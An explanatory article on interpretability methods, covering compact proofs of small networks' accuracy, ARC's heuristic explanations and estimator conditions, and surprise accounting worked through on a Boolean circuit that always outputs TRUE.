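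The "cubic" proof relies only on the way the head's average and the direct path add up to the output, and on the claim that position hardly matters. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, both 12 and 31 can draw the head's attention away from 50. Because the head averages what it copies, a mixture of the two can't do more damage than the worse one alone. So if the model is right on every sequence that contains 50, ends in 7, and fills the other places using 50, 7 and just one of 12 or 31, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. Apart from a small factor for length, the number of cases scales with 64 cubed, however long the sequence is. For each case, the program assumes the least favourable order.

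The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, and the researchers estimate that it takes about one four-millionth of the work of brute force. That is only enough work to run the model on about four of the 16.8 million sequences.

Even shorter proofs must avoid checking every combination of three numbers, so they rely on the rest of the explanation. The head favours larger numbers in much the same way whatever the last number is, so the program can group together all competitors that are smaller than the maximum by at least a chosen gap. It then treats the head as if it copies the most harmful of them. If a competitor falls inside the gap, the program counts the sequence as an error, even though the model may well get it right. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 variants of this "sub-cubic" proof. Together with the cubic and brute-force proofs, these made 102 proof strategies, which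 they ran on all 151 models.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The last column gives the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the model has the structure used in the proof. For brute force, that means 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer values unexplained, which is the main evidence that they contain more understanding. Shorter proofs also have looser bounds, so ranking explanations by the bound alone would put brute force first.

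Among proofs of the same length, a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. This simplification is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others, and the models it fits better tend to get tighter bounds. The correlation is moderate, accounting for 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

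The same proofs work for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues tried them on 604 more models, which had to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The true figure, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

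### Rival explanations of one kind of network

Finding the largest number has an obvious solution, so proofs have little chance to settle a dispute there. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs on a task where published explanations disagreed. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. A brute-force check of all 14,400 pairs gives an average accuracy of 100%.

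Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and uses its neurons to multiply the two matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed an account based on cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to third place". In their account, each neuron has its own coset and is inactive when the right answer is in it. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the coset.

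Both accounts describe patterns that Wu and colleagues found in every network they examined, but they couldn't get a useful bound from either account. When they turned the coset account into a proof, it guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0% for each of the 100 networks. The account doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds when the answer lies outside its set, or how much it raises the score of each outside answer, so the program has to use the worst case for both. The matrix account treats the neurons' nonlinear step, where the multiplication is supposed to happen, as a black box.

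In their new explanation, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. The main example has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. When the contributions of all the pairs are added up, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. An idealised network with exactly this structure would therefore score the right answer above the next-best one by the same margin on every input, so a single run is enough to measure the margin. The program then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones, and counts the input pairs for which this difference is smaller than the margin.

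This proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For about half of them it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation, though they were as accurate as the others. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others a direction that all the pairs should have shared varied from pair to pair. Excluding the networks that did not fit left 55, with an average guaranteed accuracy of 91.7%.

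The intervention experiments that Stander and colleagues used to support the coset account did not settle whether it was true, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiments on a network for which it could not be true. Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation. A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and they concede that their program for the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

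### Adding numbers by estimating an area

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) also examines the neurons' nonlinear step. Its networks add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such a network places the numbers around circles. It averages the positions of a and b, which gives an angle halfway between them, and a layer of 512 neurons then doubles that angle. The researchers had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input, so they could not explain how the neurons did it.

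Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a candidate answer, and k sets how often the numbers wind around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder.

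The proof bounds the error of this approximation. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the first term is linear and easy to handle, so the bound concerns only the second. The slope of the corresponding curve never exceeds 2, so at any point a rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most twice the distance to the point where the neuron evaluates the curve. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass over the neurons and gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c.

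For the four values of k that the main network uses, the guaranteed error is 48% to 70% of the quantity being estimated, while the measured error is only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues count any guarantee below 100% as meaningful, but the 85% given by a naive bound is a fairer comparison. They trained 151 networks and applied the proof to the 100 whose neurons fit the explanation best. In the 82% of cases where the measured error was small, the median guarantee was 40%. Part of the remaining gap arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, an effect they don't know how to compute efficiently. The result covers only this layer's output, so it does not yet guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

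### How errors add up in a short proof

Suppose two parts of a network both add to the score of the right answer. The first adds 10 when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, and the second does the reverse, so the total is always 10. A program that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets zero for both, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least zero. To guarantee 10, it has to analyze the two parts together, which usually takes more work.

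This can sometimes be fixed with little extra computation. Gross and colleagues split the second part into its average effect for each value of the shared variable and a remainder. They add the average effect to the first part before looking for a minimum, and bound only the remainder separately. In the example the remainder is zero, so the program recovers the full 10. On the transformers, this raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

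The trick works because it exploits a known pattern, and errors without a pattern are harder to bound. If 10,000 independent errors each add or subtract 1 at random, their sum is typically around 100, but a proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten their proof further. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and treating the product as one simple pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

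Depth makes this worse, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows. That study aims to replace handwritten proofs with ones built from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers using one shared list of features. The proof starts from the crosscoder's description and bounds how far the real activations can be from it, one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + (new error in the layer),

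where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If each layer could double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 might grow to about 10 after ten layers.

Some of the new error comes from features that interact. The proof is short only if the program can process each feature separately, but a neuron applies ReLU to the sum of their contributions. If two features contribute 3 and −2, separate processing gives 3 + 0 = 3, while the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total size of the contributions. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in its description. The guarantee for the full model was still vacuous, although *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports useful bounds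 within single layers.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural-network verification tools to find subnetworks that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. This is stronger than agreement on a sample of test sentences, but it applies only to that region and does not show that the model itself is accurate.

### Whether proof is too strict

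ARC funded the work on the largest-number task, but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. In ARC's example, one neuron in a vision network detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, which seems to explain the later neuron's behaviour. Proving anything about that behaviour would also require ruling out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the first, whereas researchers normally assume there is no such neuron until someone finds it.

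Ruling out such interactions means proving that structure is absent, which is often extremely hard. Almost everyone expects each digit to make up a tenth of π's decimal places in the long run, but nobody has proved it. ARC also cites the Collatz conjecture (that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1), the behaviour of certain cryptographic hash functions, and the spread of a gas through a room. All of these have good informal arguments but no proof. For the largest-number models, ARC's own estimate approximates the error terms of the cubic proof instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy.

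Gross and colleagues answer that proofs are hard to write because networks are hard to understand. On this view, a loose bound reveals a gap in the explanation that better interpretability will close. The results on networks that combine rearrangements support this view, since many of the failed proofs did correspond to something the explanation had missed. Their own results on the attention matrices are evidence against it. The errors there were small and had no known pattern, so the loose bound may not have reflected anything left to understand.

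Gross went further in his interview with Filan, saying that he had not met any fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He suggested retraining networks to suppress activity that does nothing, and to make activity systematic where it is noise for one purpose but useful for another. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but checking this means comparing every pair. If the vectors followed a regular design, one calculation could cover them all. Both remedies could suit an engineer who can choose what to deploy, but they change the network, so the resulting proof doesn't explain why the original behaves as it does.

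His other defence doesn't depend on reaching large models. If an automated system writes explanations, its designers need a score that it can't raise by producing merely plausible ones, and a valid proof is hard to fake. *Evaluating Explanations* likewise treats compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other means, with tightness measuring accuracy and compactness measuring simplicity. But the two measures have different units, so comparing them doesn't show whether a 95% guarantee from 2²⁵ operations is better than a 70% guarantee from 2²¹. ARC's surprise accounting measures the counterparts of both in bits. The two camps aren't entirely opposed on worst-case reasoning either, since Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case heuristic estimates might be the way to deal with compounding errors.

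## Heuristic explanations, and what makes one correct

Anyone who estimates a network's typical behaviour has to decide what to assume about the parts nobody has analysed. A proof must allow for the worst they could do. Heuristic explanations use a more lenient default, the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state it as a rule for estimating the average of a product:

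E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y],

where E[X] is the average, or expected, value of X. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

The digits of π show how natural the rule is. Nobody knows a reason for any digit to be more common than the others, so we give a 7 a probability of 1/10 at a decimal place that nobody has computed. Nobody knows of a link between distant places, so we give a probability of 1/100 to two such places both holding a 7. Neither step is a proof, but it is hard to see what else to guess.

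ARC's curve-detector example applies the same rule to a network. Suppose an early neuron adds 5 to the input of a later neuron when an image contains a curve, and the later neuron becomes active when its total input exceeds 3. A hundred other neurons also feed the later one. To prove that it responds to curves, we would have to show that the other hundred never subtract a total of 2 or more when a curve is present. In the heuristic explanation, we presume that their contributions are unrelated to curves. If those contributions average zero over all images, our best guess is that they average zero on curves too, which leaves an input of 5. If someone later found an "anti-curve" neuron that subtracts 4 on the same images, the input would be 1, and we would have to withdraw the conclusion.

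Gabriel Wu's estimate for the largest-number transformers also replaces the worst-case error terms in the cubic proof with best guesses. This brings it closer to the true accuracy than the proof's lower bound, but it also means the estimate can be too high, which a valid lower bound never is.

### Conclusions that a later argument can overturn

Heuristic explanations are defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn the conclusion even if all the evidence for it was true. Redwood Research found that interpretability explanations are defeasible too. Christiano, Neyman and Xu illustrate this with prime numbers. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, so we should expect infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians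 believe this, though nobody has proved it. But the same reasoning also gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1. This is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

The probabilities in such an argument cover only the uncertainty due to chance. The simple estimate predicts about one pair of primes that differ by 2 between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none, or several, would not be very surprising. The estimate does not account for the possibility that the two events are related in a way nobody has noticed.

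Noticing a relation often changes an estimate only slightly. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers that chance, and the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A valid correction can also leave an estimate badly wrong. Wu corrects his estimate of the number of Sudoku grids by starting from grids whose three-by-three blocks are already valid. This raises it from almost zero to about 15,000, which is still far too low.

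The estimate for the equation a³ + b³ = c³ changed more dramatically. If perfect cubes were scattered at random, the equation would almost certainly have solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three of them below a million. A search finds none. This would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so it suggests that something is wrong with the argument but doesn't show what. The argument misses an algebraic identity that generates larger solutions from any given one. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Once we know this, the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

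Christiano, Neyman and Xu give a similar example with a Boolean circuit. It has three random inputs, and its output is TRUE when exactly one of two AND gates is TRUE. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, each AND gate is TRUE with probability 3/8, and the estimate for the output is

(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%.

The output is actually TRUE for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. The two AND gates share an input, so they tend to be TRUE together. Pointing this out gives a reason to lower the estimate and explains why the circuit outputs TRUE less often than you would expect from looking at each gate separately.

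### A best guess given what is known

We can't judge a heuristic explanation only by how close its estimate is, since errors can cancel to produce a close estimate, and chance may account for the gap in a poor one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu instead ask what rules should turn arguments into estimates. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). Like a program that checks formal proofs, it uses only the arguments it receives. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict without a valid proof, it always returns a number.

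*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows how such guesses should change. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. Before anyone calculates a root, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the guess for Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The square root of 101 is 10.049875…, so its sixth decimal digit is 5, and the guess becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for the square root of 102 is 4, which takes the guess back to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. Once all the digits are known, the guess is 78, the true sum.

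The initial guess was 12 too high, but it was the right guess for someone who had calculated nothing. The sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13, so a miss of 12 is ordinary. Raising the guess to 100 after seeing the first 5 would have been a mistake, because nothing links that digit to the other nineteen.

Sampling does make inferences of that kind, and this is the main difference between a deductive estimate and one based on trial runs. Suppose a Boolean circuit has 20 inputs, and so 1,048,576 possible input combinations, and that it outputs TRUE on all 100 that we try. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs TRUE. In Wu's account, a deductive estimator that started at 50% should correct only those 100 cases, which moves the estimate to 50.005%. That is plainly a worse bet, but it keeps the estimate tied to what has been explained, so the estimate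 rises substantially only when someone identifies the feature of the circuit that makes it output TRUE. Christiano, Neyman and Xu admit that they can't define this distinction formally, and their general definition of a heuristic estimator would also allow sampling.

### Conditions for coherent estimates

They can, however, state conditions that any reasonable estimator should meet. Three of them have simple formulas:

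- **Constants:** G(c | Π) = c for any constant c.
- **Linearity:** G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs:** a proof that Y ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.

The estimator should also ignore irrelevant arguments, give the same estimate even if arguments are reordered or repeated, and presume independence by default. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

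Linearity is easy to violate. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. One cautious-looking rule is to guess the midpoint of a quantity's proven range. This gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1 and the rest are 0, so they add up to 1, but the guesses add up to 2.

The presumption of independence can itself conflict with respect for proofs if we apply it carelessly. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance (here, the average product) is 0.9 for X and Y and also for Y and Z. Nobody has calculated it for X and Z, so we presume it is 0. Then

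E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible, because the average of a square can't be negative. A better default is that X and Z are related only through Y. Their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate is 0.42. This repair works for pairs, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not know an efficient equivalent for relations among many quantities. Cumulant propagation, their method for carrying such statistics through a calculation, has the same defect.

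The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If you knew that the next argument would raise your estimate, you should have raised it already. The simplest version, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

In the square-root example, someone who knows only the first digit guesses 90.5. If asked to predict their guess after seeing the second digit, they should also answer 90.5, even though that guess will be 90.

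A stronger condition, error orthogonality, says that no estimate based on the same arguments should help to predict the error:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0 whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π.

Without the restriction, an estimate could be faulted for not using information that was unavailable when it was made. Let X be the first digit, and suppose the guess for the sum is 90 because nobody has revealed any digits. Someone who learned X could predict the error, since a high first digit means that 90 is probably too low. If Π₁ contains that digit and Π does not, the expression above equals 8.25, the variance of a random digit, instead of 0, even though 90 was a sound estimate without the digit.

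Christiano, Hilton and colleagues found two problems with these conditions. An estimator might satisfy them by a trick, detecting when the question is about its own future output and returning its current estimate. Every formula of this kind also contains the estimator's own code, so it gives little help in working out what that code should be.

They therefore tried a condition called accuracy, which replaces the outer estimate with a real average over many similar expressions:

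E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0.

Here X is some quantity that is easy to compute and helps to predict Y. If the average is not zero, adding a multiple of X would improve the estimate. But this condition can favour unreasonable estimators, as the permanent of a matrix shows. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, so for the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) it is 10. Larger permanents are extremely hard to calculate, but the presumption of independence suggests three quick estimates. For this grid, they are:

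- twice the product of the row averages: R = 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5;
- twice the product of the column averages: C = 2 × 2 × 3 = 12;
- twice the square of the overall average: M = 2 × 2.5² = 12.5.

A natural way to merge the three estimates is R × C / M, which gives 10.08 for this grid but fails the accuracy condition. If the entries of two-by-two grids are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the only weighted sum of the three that is accurate with respect to each of them is 0.8(R + C) − 0.4M, which gives 13 for this grid. For a grid with one 10 and three zeros, the weighted sum gives −5, although a permanent of non-negative numbers can't be negative. R × C / M gives the right answer for that grid, 0.

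Another test case was estimating the average product of many correlated bell-curve variables. Calculating the weights for an accurate combination was computationally intractable there. ARC rejected accuracy for these reasons and left open how to formalise unpredictable errors. It kept linearity and respect for proofs, but these are not enough, since Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes estimators that satisfy both and still behave unreasonably. ARC then took a different approach to the same problem, modelling the statistical distribution of a network's activations.

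There is therefore no formal test of whether a heuristic explanation is correct. The working standard is that its deductive steps are valid, it assumes independence only where no relation is known, and its estimate accounts for every relation described in it. Mathematicians seem to manage with a similar standard. Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal rule for excluding bad ones.

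### True arguments that mislead

A more practical objection is that someone can steer the estimate by choosing which true facts to reveal. Of the twenty digits in the square-root example, nine are 5 or higher and add up to 60. Someone who wants a high estimate can reveal only those nine, which moves the guess to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who wants a low estimate can reveal only the other eleven, which add up to 18, and move the guess to 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. Both guesses are further from the actual sum of 78 than the original guess of 90.

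This can't happen with proofs, since a valid proof can only narrow the range of possible answers. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that no heuristic estimator, however good, will improve with every true argument. They also show that some obvious remedies fail:

- **More arguments.** The guess must reach 78 once all twenty digits are known, but some infinite sums never settle. If the terms have random signs and shrink slowly enough, the whole sum is finite while the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone can then push the guess as high as they like by revealing positive terms.
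- **A debate between opponents.** Suppose 1,000 terms equal 2 and 2,000 terms equal −1, so the true sum is 0. If each side reveals 500 terms in its own favour, the guess is 1,000 − 500 = 500, because the first side's terms are larger.
- **Proved limits on the answer.** There are quantities that provably lie between −1 and 1 for which selected arguments can keep moving the guess from near one limit to near the other.

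Their main reply is that the estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Someone who knows how the arguments were chosen should use that knowledge. For example, if a determined advocate could find only a weak case for a high number, that is evidence for a lower one. But a heuristic estimator can't make this adjustment, because it receives only the arguments and no information about how they were chosen.

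They also suspect that the most serious failures affect only badly behaved quantities. For well-behaved ones, they hope for an estimator that meets a stronger requirement: there should be an argument π for an estimate μ such that

G(Y | Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π,

even if the rest of Π is an adversary's selection. The estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 2 seems to be of this kind, since any valid argument that changed it much would be a major discovery in number theory. Nobody has an estimator that achieves this in general, so it remains a hope.

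It is also unclear whether a network's accuracy is well behaved in this sense. In a finite network, selected arguments must eventually lead to the right answer, but it may take so many that checking every input would be no more work. The risk of being misled by selected arguments is greatest for the partial explanations people want. Researchers usually know a model's accuracy before they try to explain it. If the model scores 99% and they stop looking when their estimate reaches 99%, they may have found structure that raises accuracy but missed both structure that lowers it and further structure that compensates. The estimate would then be right by coincidence. One safeguard is to apply the same explanation to a different set of inputs, where the omissions might no longer cancel.

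### What interpretability researchers already do

Christiano, Neyman and Xu class both interpretability and heuristic arguments as uncertain and defeasible, and much of the reasoning in the two is already the same. For example, the account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names picks out 26 attention heads and rests on the presumption that the other 118 make no systematic difference. The backup heads illustrate defeasibility. Because the name movers appear to supply the answer, it is natural to infer that the model would fail without them. We have to give up that inference once we learn that other heads take over, although the description of the name movers is still true.

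Resampling ablation even applies the presumption of independence, because it makes an activation independent of the current input. But the usual informal account doesn't yield a number, so researchers have to run the network to get one. It also has no agreed rule for combining two partial accounts, the difficulty that arose with the permanent. And it rarely gives a default estimate for a network that nobody has said anything about. ARC suggests using the loss of a network with random weights as that default, which would be high. Each argument about the trained network's structure should then bring the estimate closer to that network's actual, lower loss.

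Informal accounts also depend on strong assumptions about how networks store information, and ARC expects formal heuristic arguments to avoid those assumptions. But ARC would still call an argument "short" if it were as large as the model, and an argument that large could include millions of separate facts about the weights. Some of those facts might be coincidences that move the estimate in the right direction, so a good estimate is weak evidence that the argument is correct until we also know how many facts the argument needed to reach it.

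## Surprise accounting: scoring an explanation in bits

Surprise accounting scores an explanation by how well it predicts the behaviour and also by how much it had to find in the model to do so. Jacob Hilton of ARC set out the method in June 2024, with the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Both parts are in bits, and a lower total is better. The surprise of the explanation covers whatever its author found in the model that could have turned out otherwise. A feature that had probability p before anyone looked adds log₂(1/p) bits. The surprise of the behaviour is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability someone who knew only the explanation would assign to the model's behaviour.

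The probabilities in surprise accounting describe what to expect of a model after learning some facts about it and before working out the rest, so even the features of a fixed model can have probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to tossing a coin whose chance of heads is itself a random number between 0 and 1. The right probability to give heads depends on what someone knows. It is 1/2 for someone who knows only this setup, the coin's actual chance of heads for someone who knows that chance, and 0 or 1 for someone who has seen the coin land.

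An explanation that only reveals part of the answer doesn't lower the total surprise. For example, the seventh decimal digit of √101 is 6. With no information, each digit has probability 1/10, so the surprise of the 6 is log₂10, or 3.32 bits. Suppose someone proves that the digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8. That result had probability 4/10, so it adds 1.32 bits to the explanation. The 6 now has probability 1/4, which leaves 2 bits of surprise, and the total is still 3.32. To lower the total, a finding has to remove more surprise from the behaviour than it adds to the explanation.

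ARC compares the surprise of the explanation to the length of a proof, and the remaining surprise to how loose the proof's bound is. Both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so they can be added, unlike proof length and tightness. The sum resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a score for choosing between statistical models, except that here the model is fixed and only the explanation varies.

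Surprise is only roughly comparable to proof length, because every operation makes a proof longer, but a step adds surprise only if its result could have been different. In Hilton's example, someone has already explained the output of one part of a Boolean circuit and then checks that output on a particular input. The check adds no surprise, because the explanation already implied the result. Steps that would work on any model also add no surprise. In *AlgZoo*, ARC rewrites a small network in an exactly equivalent form before analysing it, and counts no surprise for this because the rewriting does not depend on the network's parameters.

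### A Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs and 15 gates. In the top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two combine those results, and one combines the last two. The bottom half combines the same eight inputs with another seven gates in the same arrangement, and a final gate joins the two halves. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and any connection into a gate may pass through a NOT. The choices of gates and NOTs look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

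**No explanation.** Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Someone who knows nothing about the gates would give each combination a 1/2 probability of outputting TRUE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. Running the circuit doesn't lower this total, because each TRUE it outputs adds 1 bit. Checking half the combinations produces 128 bits of surprise and leaves 128, and checking all of them produces 256 and leaves none. This total matches the baseline for proofs that contain no understanding.

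**The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, and the total falls to

1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107.25 bits.

As a heuristic explanation, this observation removes more than half of the surprise. It would be worthless as the start of a proof, because an OR gate can still output FALSE and the observation doesn't rule that out for any input.

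**The pattern of NOT gates.** Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs where the circuit's inputs enter the first gates, exactly one connection has a NOT. In the seven pairs further on, including the pair that enters the final gate, either both connections have a NOT or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs could have gone the other way, so the pattern adds 15 bits of surprise.

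The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. We can measure this with a correlation that is −1 if two values always disagree, 0 if they agree half the time, and 1 if they always agree. Each input to a first-layer gate is the opposite of its counterpart, so the inputs have a correlation of −1. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs also always disagree. If both are ANDs or both are ORs, their outputs agree half the time. We haven't yet noticed how the gates match up, so we treat the two cases as equally likely, and the correlation after the first layer averages −0.5.

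The correlation halves again at each later layer. Hilton gives only a rough reason for this and leaves the precise argument to the reader, but it is short. Write TRUE as 1 and FALSE as −1, so that

AND(a, b) = (a + b + ab − 1)/2 and OR(a, b) = (a + b − ab + 1)/2.

Let a and b be the inputs to a gate in the top half, and a′ and b′ the inputs to its counterpart. The correlation between the two outputs is the average of their product. If each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, independently of the other, the terms with ab and the constants cancel on average, leaving the average of (a + b)(a′ + b′)/4. If a has correlation ρ with a′, b has correlation ρ with b′, and the other pairs are unrelated, this average is 2ρ/4 = ρ/2. A NOT on both connections, or on neither, leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation therefore goes from −1 to −0.5 to −0.25, and reaches −0.125 at the two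 inputs of the final gate.

The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE. Unrelated inputs would do this with probability 0.25. A correlation of −0.125 reduces that to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. The total is now

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

**The pattern of AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Seven pairs of gates follow this rule, at a cost of 7 bits. De Morgan's laws now finish the explanation:

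NOT (a AND b) = (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and NOT (a OR b) = (NOT a) AND (NOT b).

By De Morgan's laws, opposite gates with opposite inputs produce opposite outputs. The first layer has opposite inputs, so its outputs are opposite, and the same is true of every later layer. The final gate therefore receives a value and its negation, one of which must be TRUE. De Morgan's laws hold for every circuit, so using them adds no bits to the score, and the behaviour has no surprise left once they are applied.

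| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final gate, NOT pattern and AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The bit counts assume that each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR, and that each connection was equally likely to have a NOT or not. Hilton calls this choice somewhat arbitrary, and whether any explanation could score below 23 bits depends partly on it.

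The rule about free steps is not meant to make every logical consequence free. A complete list of the circuit's parts would take 45 bits, one for each of the 15 gates and one for each of the 30 connections that might have a NOT. Every output follows logically from that list, so if logical consequences were always free, the list would explain any behaviour of any circuit this size for 45 bits. Christiano and colleagues don't even require a heuristic estimator to reflect the fact that 2 × 2 is 4 until it is given an argument that computes it. ARC says that checking a deep network region by region could take far more bits than its weights do, which would make no sense if listing the weights made every check free. A run of the circuit is free only after someone has given a reason for it to output TRUE. Nobody has defined exactly what counts as such a reason, and Hilton acknowledges that much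 of the accounting is still ambiguous or informal.

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but the best explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random. Similarly, if a network has memorised a set of facts, ARC considers a table of those facts a good enough explanation, though it may seem too trivial, unless another explanation has a lower total. An explanation that uses some pattern by which the network generalises will have a lower total.

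### Findings that pay off only later

On its own, the pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total, because it adds 15 bits and removes 15.08. It removes about 0.059 bits for each input combination, so with 254 combinations instead of 256 it would have raised the total. But once the pattern is known, another 7 bits for the AND and OR gates remove the remaining 91.

Finding the AND/OR pattern before the NOT pattern would not have helped. Without the NOT pattern, either connection into the final gate might have had a NOT, so the gate's two inputs would still have looked unrelated. The probability of TRUE would have stayed at 0.75, and the extra 7 bits would have raised the total from 107.25 to 114.25.

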